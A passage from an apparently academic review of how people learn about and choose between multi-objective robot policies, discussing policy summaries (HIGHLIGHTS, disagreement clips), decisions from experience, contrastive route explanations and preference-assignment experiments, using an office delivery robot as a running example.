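In step 1, the numbers 9, −10 and 1 work for runs with no bumps, one bump and ten bumps, respectively, and lead to set A. The same numbers with their signs reversed work equally well and lead to set B. Both sets meet every requirement, but someone who sees only set A won't learn that Q4 sometimes hits ten things in one trip.

A designer who knows in advance which event matters can make sure the videos include it. Suppose the designer adds a second objective that equals 1 for any run with more than one bump and 0 otherwise. Its average for Q4 is 0.03, so any valid set has to give exactly 3% of its weight to such runs. This takes up to three videos instead of two. The set can still leave out events the designer didn't list, which people were supposed to discover by watching.

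Shao and colleagues can ignore the difference between sets A and B because they assume that a person's utility is a weighted sum of the objectives, so only averages matter. One of their own examples fits that assumption less well. Driving to the airport takes 40 minutes 90% of the time and 3 hours when there is an accident, while the subway always takes an hour. Driving averages 54 minutes, so under that assumption a person who only wants to minimise time should drive. But many travellers with a plane to catch would take the subway, and the model can represent that choice only if arriving late counts as a separate objective.

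The sets are part of a method for finding a person's best policy by asking questions. The person first picks a favourite from the policies that are each best on one objective, then answers questions about how much other policies are worth relative to the favourite. For the office robot, a question might be, "Would you rather have P4 every day, or P3 on 60% of days and no delivery on the others?" The computer raises or lowers the 60% after each answer, halving the remaining range each time, until the person can't tell the two options apart. It then uses these ratios to calculate the weights and, from them, the best policy.

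Because each answer halves the range, the number of questions grows slowly, on the order of k × log(k/ε), where ε is the smallest difference in utility that the person can notice. The guarantee on quality is weaker. In one version of the algorithm, the loss compared with the person's ideal policy is at most a constant times k^(13/6) × ε^(1/3). Making this bound ten times smaller therefore requires a person who can notice differences a thousand times smaller. The proof also assumes that the person answers without mistakes and that the simulator's probabilities are known exactly. Shao and colleagues describe the weighted runs as more interpretable than a list of states and actions. This is surely true, but they support it with argument rather than an experiment on people.

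### Seeing outcomes or reading probabilities

A viewer learns about risk from a weighted set in two ways, by watching the video to see what happens and by reading the label to see how often it happens. Psychologists have compared these two ways of learning directly, in experiments that used money rather than robots.

The best-known experiment is in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, 2004). One hundred students at the Technion in Haifa chose between pairs of gambles. Half read the amounts and probabilities. The other half saw two unlabelled buttons, and each click produced one outcome drawn from that button's gamble. They could click as often as they liked before choosing which gamble to play for real money. Each student faced three of the six pairs of gambles, so 25 students in each group faced each pair.

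The share who picked the gamble with the higher average payoff differed between the two groups by a mean of 36 percentage points across the six pairs, and the difference was statistically significant for five of them. In the pair most like a choice about a robot with rare accidents, people chose between a certain loss of 3 points and a 10% chance of losing 32, which is slightly worse on average (a loss of 3.2). Of those who read the probabilities, 36% chose the risky option, compared with 72% of those who sampled.

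Small samples explain much of this. The median student clicked only 15 times per pair, or about seven times per button. Across all the problems, 78% of students saw the rare outcome less often than its probability implied. In the pair above, 12 students saw the large loss less often than expected, and all 12 chose the gamble with that loss. Of the 13 who saw it at least as often as expected, six (46%) chose it. That is much closer to the 36% in the group that read the probabilities, although 13 people are too few for a firm conclusion.

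The order of the outcomes seemed to matter too. The second half of a student's sample predicted 75% of final choices, compared with 59% for the first half. If the same is true of robot videos, a bump in the last run would influence people more than the same bump in the first.

The results closely matched those of an earlier experiment in which people made repeated choices and learned from the payoffs. Later studies have repeatedly found a gap between how people respond to described and experienced risks, but its cause is less settled. In *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, Barron and Ursino (2013) recount a 2006 objection that people who sample may not have seen enough rare events, but they argue for an effect beyond this sampling error. A designer of robot videos can fix sampling error by showing more runs or a representative selection. But if people also give too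 little weight to rare events they have seen, even a perfectly representative selection would leave them too relaxed about the risk.

People who read about a small chance tend to choose as if it were larger than it is. Being told that Q2 has a disastrous run 3% of the time might therefore make somebody too quick to reject it, whereas watching five clean runs might have the opposite effect.

Simulated experience can also help people judge probabilities. In *Sequentially Simulated Outcomes*, Hogarth and Soyer (2011) tested whether "kind" experience, which reflects the true probabilities, helps when a description is hard to understand. They contrast it with "wicked" experience, which misleads. In their first experiment, people with different levels of statistical training answered seven well-known probability problems, with and without watching simulated outcomes one after another. One was the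 Monty Hall problem, in which a contestant decides whether to switch doors after the host opens a losing one. In the second experiment, participants interpreted a statistical analysis to judge an investment. Even those with little statistical knowledge became accurate after seeing the simulated outcomes, and many preferred learning that way. An earlier version of the paper, *Experiencing simulated outcomes*, explains that the design draws on how efficiently people register frequencies when they see events one at a time.

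These findings are compatible with the ones from Haifa. The Haifa gambles could be described in one line, whereas probability puzzles are notoriously confusing in words. Hogarth and Soyer also measured whether people judged probabilities correctly, not which risks they chose to take. In their terms, five random runs of Q2 are usually "wicked" (misleading) experience, while a hundred quick runs would be fairly "kind" (representative).

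In *The Role of Experience Sampling and Graphical Displays on One's Investment Risk Appetite*, Kaufmann, Weber and Haisley (2013) had participants divide money between a risky fund and a risk-free one. Each participant first learned about the risk from numbers, sampled returns, a graph, or a "risk tool" that combined these formats. People who used the risk tool put more money into the risky fund. They also recalled its expected return and chance of a loss more accurately, which suggests that ignorance of the risk was not why they invested more. Still, a display that leads people to take more risk isn't neutral, which matters for robots because a user may be accepting risks on behalf of other people nearby.

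A version for robots might show a dot for each of 100 simulated deliveries, coloured by the number of bumps, and let the user click on any dot to watch that run. The dots would show how often bumps happen, and the videos would show what a bump looks like. But none of these experiments involved a robot, and their participants sampled amounts of money or answers to puzzles, which take only a moment to absorb. A delivery lasts minutes and has several objectives, so people may stop watching well before even the seven samples per option that the Haifa students drew.

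## Which moments of a policy's behaviour help people understand it?

Most of a delivery is uneventful, so a person who watches whole runs mostly sees an empty corridor. A policy summary is a short selection of moments from a policy's runs, chosen to show how the policy behaves. The motorway videos in which Osika and colleagues noticed a car hanging back were policy summaries. A person or a rule chooses the moments, and that choice affects what viewers learn.

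### Picking moments by what is at stake

Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, treat a state as important when a wrong action there would be costly. They measure importance as

I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

where Q(s, a) is the total reward the robot can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on. The maximum and minimum are over all the actions available in that state.

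The example here is P3, the office policy that uses the public corridor, where each minute costs $1 and each bump costs $10. Rewards are costs with a minus sign. The figures for the first two states are made up. The figures for the junction are the total costs of P3 and P2, assuming the robot would drive like P2 if it turned towards the private rooms.

| State | Best action | Worst action | Importance if a room costs $2 | Importance if a room costs $10 |
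|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty corridor | Full speed, −6.00 | Slow down, −6.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Person in the copy-room doorway | Slow down, −7 | Full speed, −13 | 6 | 6 |
| Junction | Corridor, −13 | Private rooms, −15 or −31 | 2 | 18 |

A summary with space for one clip would show the doorway if a room costs $2 and the junction if a room costs $10. P3 is the cheapest of the four policies at both prices, so the robot would behave the same way and only the summary would change. The measure needs a single score, so somebody has to set weights before it can rank moments, and those weights may differ from the viewer's.

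HIGHLIGHTS collects its clips while the simulator runs. It fills the summary with the first few states, then replaces the least important one whenever a more important state appears. Each clip includes the frames around the chosen state, because a single frame is hard to understand without context. Amir and Amir used five clips of 40 steps each, taken from 50 simulated games, and left a gap after each chosen state so that the clips wouldn't overlap.

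The most important states may all look alike. A variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV therefore compares each new state with the most similar one already in the summary and keeps the more important of the two. A less important state can then stay in the summary if it differs from the others.

### What viewers of the clips got right

Amir and Amir tested both versions in 2018 with Ms Pac-Man, an arcade game in which the player eats dots in a maze while ghosts chase her. They trained three policies for 200, 400 and 2,000 games, and the policies averaged about 2,260, 2,730 and 3,830 points respectively. Participants, recruited through a website for paid online tasks, saw summaries of two policies with the score hidden and chose one to play for them. Each correct choice earned them 10 cents.

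In the first experiment, 40 people compared policies using HIGHLIGHTS clips, random clips and clips from the start of play. The odds of a correct choice were about 2.4 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with random clips, which would raise a 50% chance of choosing correctly to about 70%. The advantage over random clips was statistically significant only for the pair of policies of medium difficulty. Clips from the start of play misled people about the easiest pair, apparently because the best policy took more risks early on.

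In a second experiment, with 48 people, the advantage over random clips held for all three pairs. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV improved on the basic version for the hardest pair but did not differ significantly from it on the other two.

Confidence was a poor guide to accuracy. People in the second experiment chose better with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips but felt no more confident. Amir and Amir suspect that viewers of a short summary don't realise what it has left out.

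Their method has other weaknesses, several of which they list themselves:

- The worst action may be one that no sensible policy would take. If driving into a wall is always possible, every state beside a wall looks important.
- The importance values come from the policy's own estimates, and a badly trained policy may fail to recognise a dangerous moment.
- The clips don't show how often a moment occurs. A doorway encounter that happens in 3% of runs takes up as much of the summary as a junction that the robot crosses every time.

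Amir and Amir want summaries to show how often events occur so that people don't give single events too much or too little weight. Some of their participants rejected a policy because one clip showed the agent being eaten.

### Showing where two policies part ways

Two good policies may behave the same way in the moments that matter most. P3 and P4 would both slow down for a person in the copy-room doorway, so their separate summaries could look the same even though P4 also moves slowly past everything else. If the summaries show different places, the viewer can't tell how the policy missing from each place would have behaved there.

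Amitai and Amir (2022), in *I Don't Think So*, address this by looking for states in which two policies would act differently. Their method works as follows:

1. The simulator follows one policy, the leader, and checks at every step which action the other policy would take.
2. When the actions differ, the simulator lets the other policy take over for a few steps and records where it ends up.
3. It then returns to the point where they split and continues with the leader.
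4. The two policies swap roles and the process starts again, because the leader determines which places the simulation reaches.
5. The method ranks the disagreements and shows the top few, with both policies on the screen at once.

The ranking depends on where the two policies are a few steps after they split. Each policy estimates how good a state is, and the method rescales these estimates to run from 0 to 1. It then adds the two policies' estimates for each end point and takes the difference between the totals. If the estimates are 0.9 and 0.8 for one end point and 0.5 and 0.6 for the other, the disagreement scores 1.7 − 1.1 = 0.6. If one policy has the car overtake on the left and the other on the right, but both end up in the same place, the score is zero.

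Amitai and Amir tested the summaries on 74 people, again recruited online, using Frogger, a game in which a frog crosses a busy road and a river. The three policies scored about 110,000, 55,000 and 50,000 points on average. One group saw HIGHLIGHTS summaries and the other saw disagreements. Everyone judged all three pairs of policies, could replay the videos, and earned a bonus for each correct answer.

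The disagreement group did better on every pair. The reported effect sizes were 0.49, 0.49 and 0.24, which for right-or-wrong answers correspond to gaps of about 49, 49 and 24 percentage points in the success rate. Participants who chose correctly were about equally confident in both groups, and the groups were similarly satisfied with the summaries. The disagreement videos also ran more slowly and showed both policies in one picture, so the choice of moments may not explain the whole difference.

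The result also qualifies the earlier success of HIGHLIGHTS. Amitai and Amir first confirmed that it helped people compare Frogger policies of very different skill. But people who saw its summaries struggled in the main study, where all three policies were reasonably good. Their version of HIGHLIGHTS measured importance as the gap in value between the best and second-best actions, so absurd worst actions did not affect it.

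A study of robot teams had a similar result. In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2026) gave 20 people recruited through university mailing lists two kinds of summary. One had a separate flowchart for each robot, and the other combined the team's work into a table of which robot does which task and a list of which tasks must come first. People answered an average of 4.25 of 6 questions correctly with the combined summary and 3.1 with the separate flowcharts, in about the same time. They rated the two similarly on six of seven measures, so their ratings mostly didn't reflect which summary had helped them more.

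In a second study with 21 people, Boggess and colleagues tested written answers to questions such as why a robot doesn't do a task. People made more correct predictions with answers that separated what must happen from what may happen than with answers that listed only certainties, and again took no longer to use them.

### A better player or a different priority?

Every question in the Pac-Man and Frogger choice tasks had a right answer because the games' scores rank the policies, and everybody who wants points should choose the same one. The four office policies have no such ranking, so two people can watch the same clips, understand them equally well and rightly choose differently.

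The same observation can also mean different things in the two cases. Some Pac-Man viewers wrongly rejected the best policy because it took risky turns, even though those risks earned it points. Someone choosing a robot to carry glassware might have good reason to reject a policy that takes similar risks.

Amitai and Amir point out that some people want a self-driving car that puts safety first, while others would accept a little less safety for more speed. Their second study, with 45 people, used a simulated motorway to test whether summaries show how policies differ in behaviour, rather than which policy is better. Disagreement summaries did no worse than HIGHLIGHTS there, a weaker result than their clear advantage in Frogger.

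Their ranking rule may hide the disagreements that matter most in a trade-off. Suppose a fast policy and a gentle one choose different actions beside a row of desks. The fast policy knocks a chair and ends up far ahead, an outcome that its own estimates rate at 0.9 and the gentle policy's rate at 0.3. The gentle policy touches nothing and ends up further back, an outcome that the fast policy's estimates rate at 0.3 and its own rate at 0.9. Both outcomes total 1.2, so the disagreement scores zero and drops to the bottom of the list. The rule ranks moments higher when both policies' estimates agree that one outcome is better, which is what a viewer needs to spot the stronger player. A designer who wants to show a trade-off could instead measure the difference between the two outcomes on each objective.

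### From a few clips to the rest of the behaviour

A summary covers a handful of states, and the viewer has to guess what the robot would do in all the others. A person who sees P3 turn into the corridor might expect it to turn the same way at similar junctions. Another might conclude that the robot avoids private rooms, and then work out what a robot with that aim would do elsewhere. Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, call the first approach imitation learning and the second inverse reinforcement learning. The best clips depend on which approach the viewer uses. Someone who generalises from similar states needs examples that resemble as many other states as possible, while someone who infers the robot's aims needs examples that reveal them.

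Lage and colleagues first simulated both kinds of viewer. In the examples they later showed people, a simulated viewer correctly predicted 67% to 100% of the test actions when the summary was designed for its way of reasoning, but 11% to 33% when the summary was designed for the other.

They then recruited 147 people online. Some saw a policy for treating HIV, with the names of the disease, drugs and blood measurements disguised. Others saw a policy for moving around a grid of coloured squares. Each person studied one summary and predicted the policy's action in nine new states.

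| | HIV treatment | Coloured grid |
|---|---|---|
| Described imitating similar examples | 78% | 15% |
| Described inferring aims | One person | 27% |
| Accuracy with a summary for imitators | 45% | 38% |
| Accuracy with a summary for inferring aims | 33% | 37% |
| Accuracy from guessing | 25% | 20% |

In the HIV task, where nearly everyone who described a clear method was imitating, people scored 12 percentage points lower with the wrong kind of summary. In the grid, the kind of summary made no difference on average, but accuracy varied with how people reasoned. Those who described inferring aims got 66% right, compared with 27% for those who described imitation. These groups had only 20 and 11 members, and because people chose their own approach, those who inferred aims may simply have been more careful.

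Lage and colleagues suggest that people imitate more in unfamiliar settings. If so, somebody new to robots might copy examples at first and infer aims later, and a summary designed for one stage would work less well for the other. People also used features that the policy ignored. Some thought the grid policy was heading for the centre of the screen, although they had been told that only the colours mattered.

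### Can people recover a robot's priorities?

Inferring aims has a precise form when a policy minimises a weighted sum. Let b be the price of a bump and r the price of entering a private room, with a minute at $1. If the robot follows P3 when all four policies are available, P3 must cost no more than each of the others:

- Compared with P1: 10 + 0.3b ≤ 6 + 0.8b + 2r, so 0.5b + 2r ≥ 4.
- Compared with P2: 10 + 0.3b ≤ 8 + 0.3b + 2r, so r ≥ 1.
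- Compared with P4: 10 + 0.3b ≤ 14 + 0.05b, so b ≤ 16.

Many prices satisfy all three conditions. A room could cost $1 or $100, for example. A well-chosen extra demonstration narrows the range. If the robot cuts through one private room to save five minutes, and nothing else changes, then r is at most 5. To prepare summaries for inferring aims, Lage and colleagues used a program that looks for demonstrations that rule out as many wrong priorities as possible.

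A viewer can rarely do this calculation, because it requires the expected results of routes that the robot didn't take. It also fails for Pareto-optimal policies that don't have the lowest weighted sum of minutes and bumps under any set of weights, such as the earlier one with 13 minutes and 0.2 bumps. A viewer who infers weights from that policy's behaviour will get them wrong.

In *Enabling Robots to Communicate Their Objectives* (2017; journal version 2019), Huang and colleagues built demonstrations around how people infer a robot's aims from its behaviour. Lage and colleagues credit such summaries with helping people anticipate a robot's actions. According to Sanneman and Shah's *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021), participants in Huang and colleagues' experiment watched demonstrations chosen on the assumption that people infer aims either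 exactly or approximately, and then had to identify the robot's best trajectory. The researchers assumed that participants already knew which features the robot's aims depended on. An office worker watching a delivery robot would have to discover those as well.

The alternative is to tell people the robot's priorities directly. Sanneman and Shah consider a full list of features and weights, a shorter list of the main ones, and a list that combines features into broader concepts. They warn that a person may understand every weight and still be unable to predict how the robot will behave. For example, someone who learns that the price of a bump has risen from $15 to $17 can't work out from that alone that the average delivery will take four minutes longer.

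Sanneman and Shah propose four ways to measure whether someone understands a robot's priorities: asking for a description, having the person select and weight features from a list, asking which of several trajectories is best, and asking for a demonstration of ideal behaviour. They score the first two by how much the person's answer overlaps with the robot's actual features and rankings. Suppose the robot uses time, bumps and rooms, and ranks a bump above a room and a room above a minute. There are then six items to identify, three features and three pairwise rankings. A person who mentions only time and bumps, and ranks bumps higher, identifies three of the six and scores 0.5. If they also mention noise, which the robot ignores, they score 3/7, or about 0.43.

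The 2021 paper is a plan for an experiment and has no results. Sanneman and Shah expected stated weights to work better in simple tasks and demonstrations in complex ones. They also expected people to understand less when they had to do a second task at the same time. People who share an office with a robot will probably be doing other work most of the time.

### Linking moments to objectives

A viewer who notices that a robot slows down at every doorway may still not know what this habit costs or gains. TREX, a method from Rajapakse, Rosero and Dusparic (2026), in *TREX*, tries to measure that by removing a type of behaviour from the training examples:

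1. It records runs of a policy at one set of weights and cuts them into short, slightly overlapping segments.
2. It groups similar segments into clusters.
3. It trains one new policy on all the segments, and then one more for each cluster with that cluster left out.
4. It compares the results on each objective.

One test used a simulated two-legged running robot that balances speed against saving energy. With the two goals weighted equally, the policy trained on all the data scored 1,781 for speed and 2,129 for energy saving. Leaving out a cluster of short, slow hops raised the speed score to 2,387 and lowered the energy score to 1,813. Leaving out a cluster of longer strides lowered the speed score to 1,273 and raised the energy score to 2,360. A designer could show these scores next to a clip of each kind of movement, so that viewers can see how it affects the trade-off.

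The figures depend on how well the new policies copy the original one. In one test with a simulated swimming robot, the policy trained on all the segments scored 70 for speed, compared with 51 for the original. That 36% difference is larger than the effect of removing any cluster at the same weights, which was at most 28%. Habits whose removal changes little may therefore be impossible to tell apart from copying errors. The method also requires training another policy for every cluster, which would take a lot of computation for a menu of a hundred policies.

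Rajapakse and colleagues report no user study. They checked the clusters by watching typical segments themselves. If removing a habit raises speed, the habit was lowering it. This is easy to get backwards, and they do so in their discussion of the slow hops, where they say the hops increase speed but use more energy.

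## Can people recognise the policy that fits a given preference?

A person can understand exactly how a policy behaves and still pick one that doesn't suit them. To detect such mistakes, experimenters often assign participants a preference, such as a price list, so that the choice has a right answer.

An assigned preference also gives people a reason to try. Eifler, Brandao and colleagues note in *Evaluating Plan-Property Dependencies* (2022) that participants have no motive of their own to resolve the conflicts in an invented task. The researchers therefore attached points to each goal and paid a bonus that grew with the total.

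### Judging one route against a price list

In 2020, Sukkerd and colleagues recruited 106 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks, and analysed the 99 who gave valid answers. Each person received a list of dollar prices per unit of travel time, collisions and intrusiveness. They then looked at three building maps, one at a time, each showing a robot's proposed route for delivering a package. For each route, they said whether it was the best available at their prices and rated their confidence from 0 to 4.

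Everyone saw the route drawn on the map, along with its expected travel time, collisions and intrusions. The 49 people in the control group saw only this. The other 50 also received contrastive explanations, which described what one to three Pareto-optimal alternative policies would gain and lose. Each alternative had its own drawing.

If the office robot proposed P3, one explanation would be that P4 would reduce the expected bumps by 0.25 but take four minutes longer, and the robot decided the improvement wasn't worth the delay. A person who would pay $30 to avoid a bump can check that decision. Fewer bumps would save them $7.50 and the extra minutes would cost them $4, so P3 is not their best route.

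The researchers fitted a logistic regression to the 297 answers. It gives the log-odds of a correct answer as

L = 0.75 + 1.34 (with explanations) − 1.01 (if the route doesn't fit the price list)

and the probability of a correct answer is 1 / (1 + e⁻ᴸ). For someone with explanations judging an unsuitable route, L is 1.08 and the probability is about 75%.

| | Route fits the price list | Route doesn't fit |
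|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 68% correct | 44% correct |
| With explanations | 89% correct | 75% correct |

These figures are the model's estimates for a typical participant and question, not counts of answers. A wrong answer about an unsuitable route means approving it, so the control group approved about 68% of suitable routes and 56% of unsuitable ones, and could hardly tell the two apart. With explanations, the approval rates were 89% for suitable routes and 25% for unsuitable ones.

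Sukkerd and colleagues describe people with explanations as 3.8 times more likely to be correct, but the figure is a ratio of odds, where the odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. For suitable routes, explanations raised the odds from about 2.1 (68% correct) to 8.1. The probability of being correct rose only by a factor of 1.3 for suitable routes and 1.7 for unsuitable ones. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 2.03 to 7.12. If the control group's 44% is accurate, people with explanations would get between 61% and 85% of the unsuitable routes right.

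The control group was about as confident on routes that were wrong for the user as on suitable ones, averaging about 2.8 out of 4 for both, even though they misjudged more than half of the unsuitable routes. Explanations raised confidence by 0.42 points. The researchers also combined accuracy and confidence into one score, counting confidence as positive for a right answer and negative for a wrong one. On unsuitable routes, the estimated score was −0.24 without explanations and 1.48 with them.

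People approved far fewer of the unsuitable routes when they were given explanations, which is good evidence that the explanations helped them judge. Each explanation ended with the robot's reasons for rejecting the alternative, but if this had simply persuaded people to accept the proposal, they would have approved more of the unsuitable routes.

The experiment is weaker evidence that the wording of the explanations helped. The control group knew the proposed route's score, because the researchers had them calculate it and let them use a calculator. But to find a better route, they had to search the map and estimate each alternative's time, collisions and intrusions themselves. The explanations supplied both the alternatives and their values. A plain table with the same information might have worked as well, but the experiment had no group that saw one.

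The participants were also unusually well prepared. Each had completed more than 50,000 online tasks with an approval rate above 97% and had passed a test on applying a price list, so an office worker might do worse. The analysis counts answers only as right or wrong, so it doesn't show whether the remaining mistakes would have cost people a few cents or many dollars.

### How the robot found its alternatives

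Showing every Pareto-optimal policy would have brought back the problem of an overwhelming menu. Sukkerd and colleagues instead looked for one alternative per objective:

1. The planner takes the robot's own policy and picks an objective to improve, such as bumps.
2. It sets a target for that objective that is better than the current value by some minimum amount.
3. It looks for the policy with the lowest total cost among those that meet the target. The other objectives keep the robot's weights. The one it is improving gets a small weight.
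4. It repeats this for each objective. If no policy can improve one of them, the explanation says that the route is already as good as possible in that respect.

Step 3 is an optimisation problem whose unknowns are x(s, a), the expected number of times the robot takes action a in state s during a delivery. If q(s, a) is the expected number of bumps that one such action adds, the target becomes

Σ x(s, a) × q(s, a) ≤ target

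Other constraints make the robot leave each state as often as it enters it, except at the start and the goal. Another allows only one action per state. Without it, the solution could be a policy that sometimes picks its action at random, which is harder to describe to a user.

The minimum improvement prevents near-identical alternatives. If the planner accepted any improvement, it might offer a route with 0.29 expected bumps instead of 0.30, and the user would learn little about the trade-off. But a large minimum might rule out every policy. The planner therefore penalises alternatives that miss this target instead of rejecting them, provided they are no worse than the robot's own policy on that objective. Sukkerd and colleagues leave open how to choose the target and the penalty.

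This filter compares only values, so it can exclude a policy that behaves very differently from those it keeps. Mone and colleagues built a test environment in which one policy on the Pareto front may always head left and its neighbour always right. If their values are close, the minimum improvement would exclude one of them, even though a person might care which way the robot goes.

Searching with the robot's weights can also hide the policy that suits the user best. Suppose the robot charges $1 a minute, $30 a bump and $2 a room, and proposes P4. No other policy has fewer bumps or enters fewer rooms, so the planner looks only for a faster alternative and finds P3. The user also pays $1 a minute, but $18 a bump and only 25 cents a room:

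| Policy | Cost to the user | What the user sees |
|---|---|---|
| P1 | $20.90 | Nothing |
| P2 | $13.90 | Nothing |
| P3 | $15.40 | The alternative |
| P4 | $14.90 | The robot's proposal |

The user compares P4 with P3, finds P4 cheaper and approves it, although P2 would have cost a dollar less. Seeing an alternative that is cheaper for the user proves that the proposal isn't the best, but not seeing one doesn't prove that it is.

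### Mixing a trade-off like paint

Sukkerd's participants judged a single proposal, whereas Shaikh and Goodrich (2017), in *Design and Evaluation of Adverb Palette*, had people pick a route from a whole Pareto set. Their robot had to cross a town quickly, stealthily (out of sight of enemies) and safely (away from obstacles). The assigned preference was a written command, such as to take a quick and safe path.

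A map showed all the Pareto-optimal routes in grey and highlighted one of them. To change the highlighted route, participants used one of three displays that treated the objectives as colours to blend:

- On the palette, they dragged dabs of red (quickly), green (stealthily) and blue (safely) into a mixing area. Two drags of red and one of blue made a mixture that was 67% quick and 33% safe.
- With sliders, they set a share for each objective. Moving one slider shifted the others so that the total stayed at 100.
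- On the prism, they moved the mouse over a coloured triangle with one objective at each corner.

A fourth display had them draw a route of their own by placing waypoints on the map.

Twenty-four people took part, all but one university students. They watched a 19-minute tutorial, practised, and then used the displays for easy and hard tasks. The three blending displays each reached at least 90% accuracy, with no significant differences, and hard tasks didn't lower accuracy. Drawing a route was less accurate, took longest and was the most work. Participants took about as long to answer with the palette as with the sliders, and longer with the prism. Their ratings of mental demand, effort and frustration followed the same pattern. They found the palette easiest to use.

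Shaikh and Goodrich's 90% is a cosine similarity, which compares the direction of the intended trade-off with that of the selected one, not the share of choices that were right. It is 100% if the proportions match and 0% if the two trade-offs share no objectives. The display starts with an equal mixture of all three objectives. If a command asks for half quick and half safe, someone who left the display there would score 82%, and someone who chose 70% quick and 30% safe would score 93%. Doing nothing can therefore score nearly as high as choosing well.

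The displays also used cosine similarity to choose a route for each mixture. They rescaled each objective so that the worst route in the set scored 0 and the best scored 1, then highlighted the route whose scores were closest in proportion to the mixture. This rule favours matching proportions over high scores. For a mixture of half quick and half safe, a route that scores 0.7 for speed, 0.7 for safety and 0 for stealth is a perfect match. It would be chosen over a route that scores 0.69, 1 and 1, even though almost anyone would prefer the second route. People can therefore set exactly the trade-off in the command and still get a poor route.

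The command and the controls also used the same words, so a participant who read "quick and safe" could look for the controls labelled "quickly" and "safely" without deciding how much extra distance a safer route was worth. This makes the task easier than applying a price list.

In a follow-up, *A Measure to Match Robot Plans to Human Intent* (2020), Shaikh and Goodrich introduced another measure of how well a route matches a stated intent. Its rankings correlated with people's average rankings, which supports the measure, but individual people's rankings could still differ considerably from it.

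### Asking what a wish would cost

The closest later test of contrastive explanations is a 2022 study by Eifler and colleagues. Participants planned truck deliveries, a parent's afternoon errands, or a Mars rover's work. Each task had 13 to 15 desirable goals that could not all be met. Participants picked some goals, looked at the resulting plan and tried again, for up to 30 minutes. Half of them could also ask why a plan left out a goal, and the answer named what they would have to give up to include it. For example, the parent can't go shopping before sports because the child would then miss music school.

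To prepare these answers, a computer found every minimal set of goals that no plan could satisfy together. If shopping first, sports and music school form such a set, a plan can satisfy any two of them but not all three. The parent's afternoon had 25 of these sets, the truck task 37 and the rover task 102.

Each task had 100 participants, split evenly between the two groups. People who could ask questions earned significantly more points throughout the parent's afternoon task, and from about the fifteenth minute of the truck task. In the rover task they started faster, but the others caught up and the difference wasn't significant. Yet people rated the explanations about equally helpful in all three tasks, at around 6 out of 7.

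This partly supports the finding of Sukkerd and colleagues that people judge trade-offs better when they can see what each option gives up. But the comparison is flawed because Eifler and colleagues removed people from the explanation group if they never asked a question, while the other group faced no such requirement. The people who remained in the explanation group may have been more diligent than those in the other group.

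The two studies also differ in that the robot's planner picked the alternative in the 2020 experiment, whereas here the user did. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) reports that the vast majority of the questions people asked about plans in three small tasks were contrastive, such as why a plan included one action rather than another. Its method adds the user's suggestion as a requirement, computes a new plan and compares it with the original. This could keep the user who was about to approve P4 from making that mistake. If they asked what would happen if the robot went through the private rooms, the planner would return P2.

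But users have to know what to ask for and be able to express it. In *Towards providing explanations for robot motion planning* (2021), Brandão, Canal and colleagues warn that drawing an alternative trajectory by hand is difficult. Their program looks for a feasible trajectory close to the drawing and asks whether the user meant that one. They tested their explanations on 29 experienced roboticists, who gave a median satisfaction rating of 6 out of 7. Non-experts would probably find drawing harder, and Shaikh and Goodrich's students did worst when they had to draw a route.

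### Satisfaction is not a test of choice

Other experiments on contrastive explanations have measured whether people like them. *A User Study on Contrastive Explanations for Multi-Effector Temporal Planning* (Liu, McAreavey and Liu, 2024) showed 128 people schedules for home appliances and a battery. Participants judged the schedules on behalf of two fictional users: Alice, who works office hours, and Bob, who works nights. One group had to ask at least five questions about each schedule, for example by requesting a different time for the washing machine. The program then computed another schedule and reported how much it would add to the bill.

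People who received explanations were more satisfied with the schedules. On a scale from 1 to 7, their average satisfaction was 5.7 for Alice's schedule and 5.6 for Bob's, compared with 5.3 and 5.0 for people who received none. Both differences were statistically significant, but the groups did not differ significantly in how easy they found the schedules to understand. Computing an explanation took about two minutes per question, and the median participant spent 55 minutes on the study with explanations, compared with 15 minutes without.

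Every schedule was the cheapest one that met the character's requirements, so people were right to be satisfied. The study can't show whether the same explanations would have made them equally satisfied with a bad one. The 2020 robot experiment could detect this because half of its routes were wrong for the participant.

Acceptance rates have the same weakness. *RADAR-X* (2020), which describes an interface for planning together with a computer, reports that 83% of participants accepted the final plan when the explanation came in smaller pieces, a higher share than when it came all at once. Smaller pieces may be easier to follow, but a high acceptance rate is good only if the plan is worth accepting.

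In a study closer to robot navigation, *Towards Transparent Robotic Planning via Contrastive Explanations*, Chen, Boggess and Feng (2020) asked 100 people on Mechanical Turk to rate seven kinds of explanation for routes on three grid maps. Adding a reason, such as that a turn led to the shortest route, raised people's ratings of their own understanding, while explaining only the most important turns lowered them. Explaining only those turns, but with several kinds of reasons, did not increase understanding, contrary to the researchers' prediction. Every route minimised distance, so participants never had to weigh one objective against another.

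### When the preference and the route are already on paper

If someone has already specified correctly how much each outcome should count, a computer can find the best policy without asking anyone. Eifler and colleagues similarly note that existing algorithms could have solved their tasks optimally. A participant who succeeds with an assigned preference has shown that they can calculate and search, but not that they could have specified how much each outcome should count. Whether people have this in mind before they see the options is a separate question.

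Assigning preferences could also underestimate people's ability to recognise the policy that fits their own. A person who hates interruptions may notice at once that P2 goes through their office, while a participant given that preference has to look up the penalty for going through a private room and multiply.

The drawings also simplified the task. In the 2020 experiment, chance affected whether the robot hit something but not which way it went, so a line on a map could show the whole route. A single line can't show a policy that waits for people in doorways or turns back when a corridor is crowded. The participants also read the expected number of collisions instead of estimating it from what they saw. If they had watched five simulated runs each of P3 and P4, about a quarter of them would not have seen fewer collisions with P4, and they could not have corrected that by calculating with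 the price list.

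## What does a choice between two trajectories express?

Someone who can't say numerically how bad a bump is may still be able to watch two runs and say which they like better. Pairwise preference learning depends on this. The person watches two trajectories, or short clips from them, and says which is better. A computer infers the person's weights from a series of these choices and can then compute the best policy for those weights.

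### From an answer to a weight

The computer needs a model of how a person with particular weights would answer. The usual model is the logistic formula

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᴰ)

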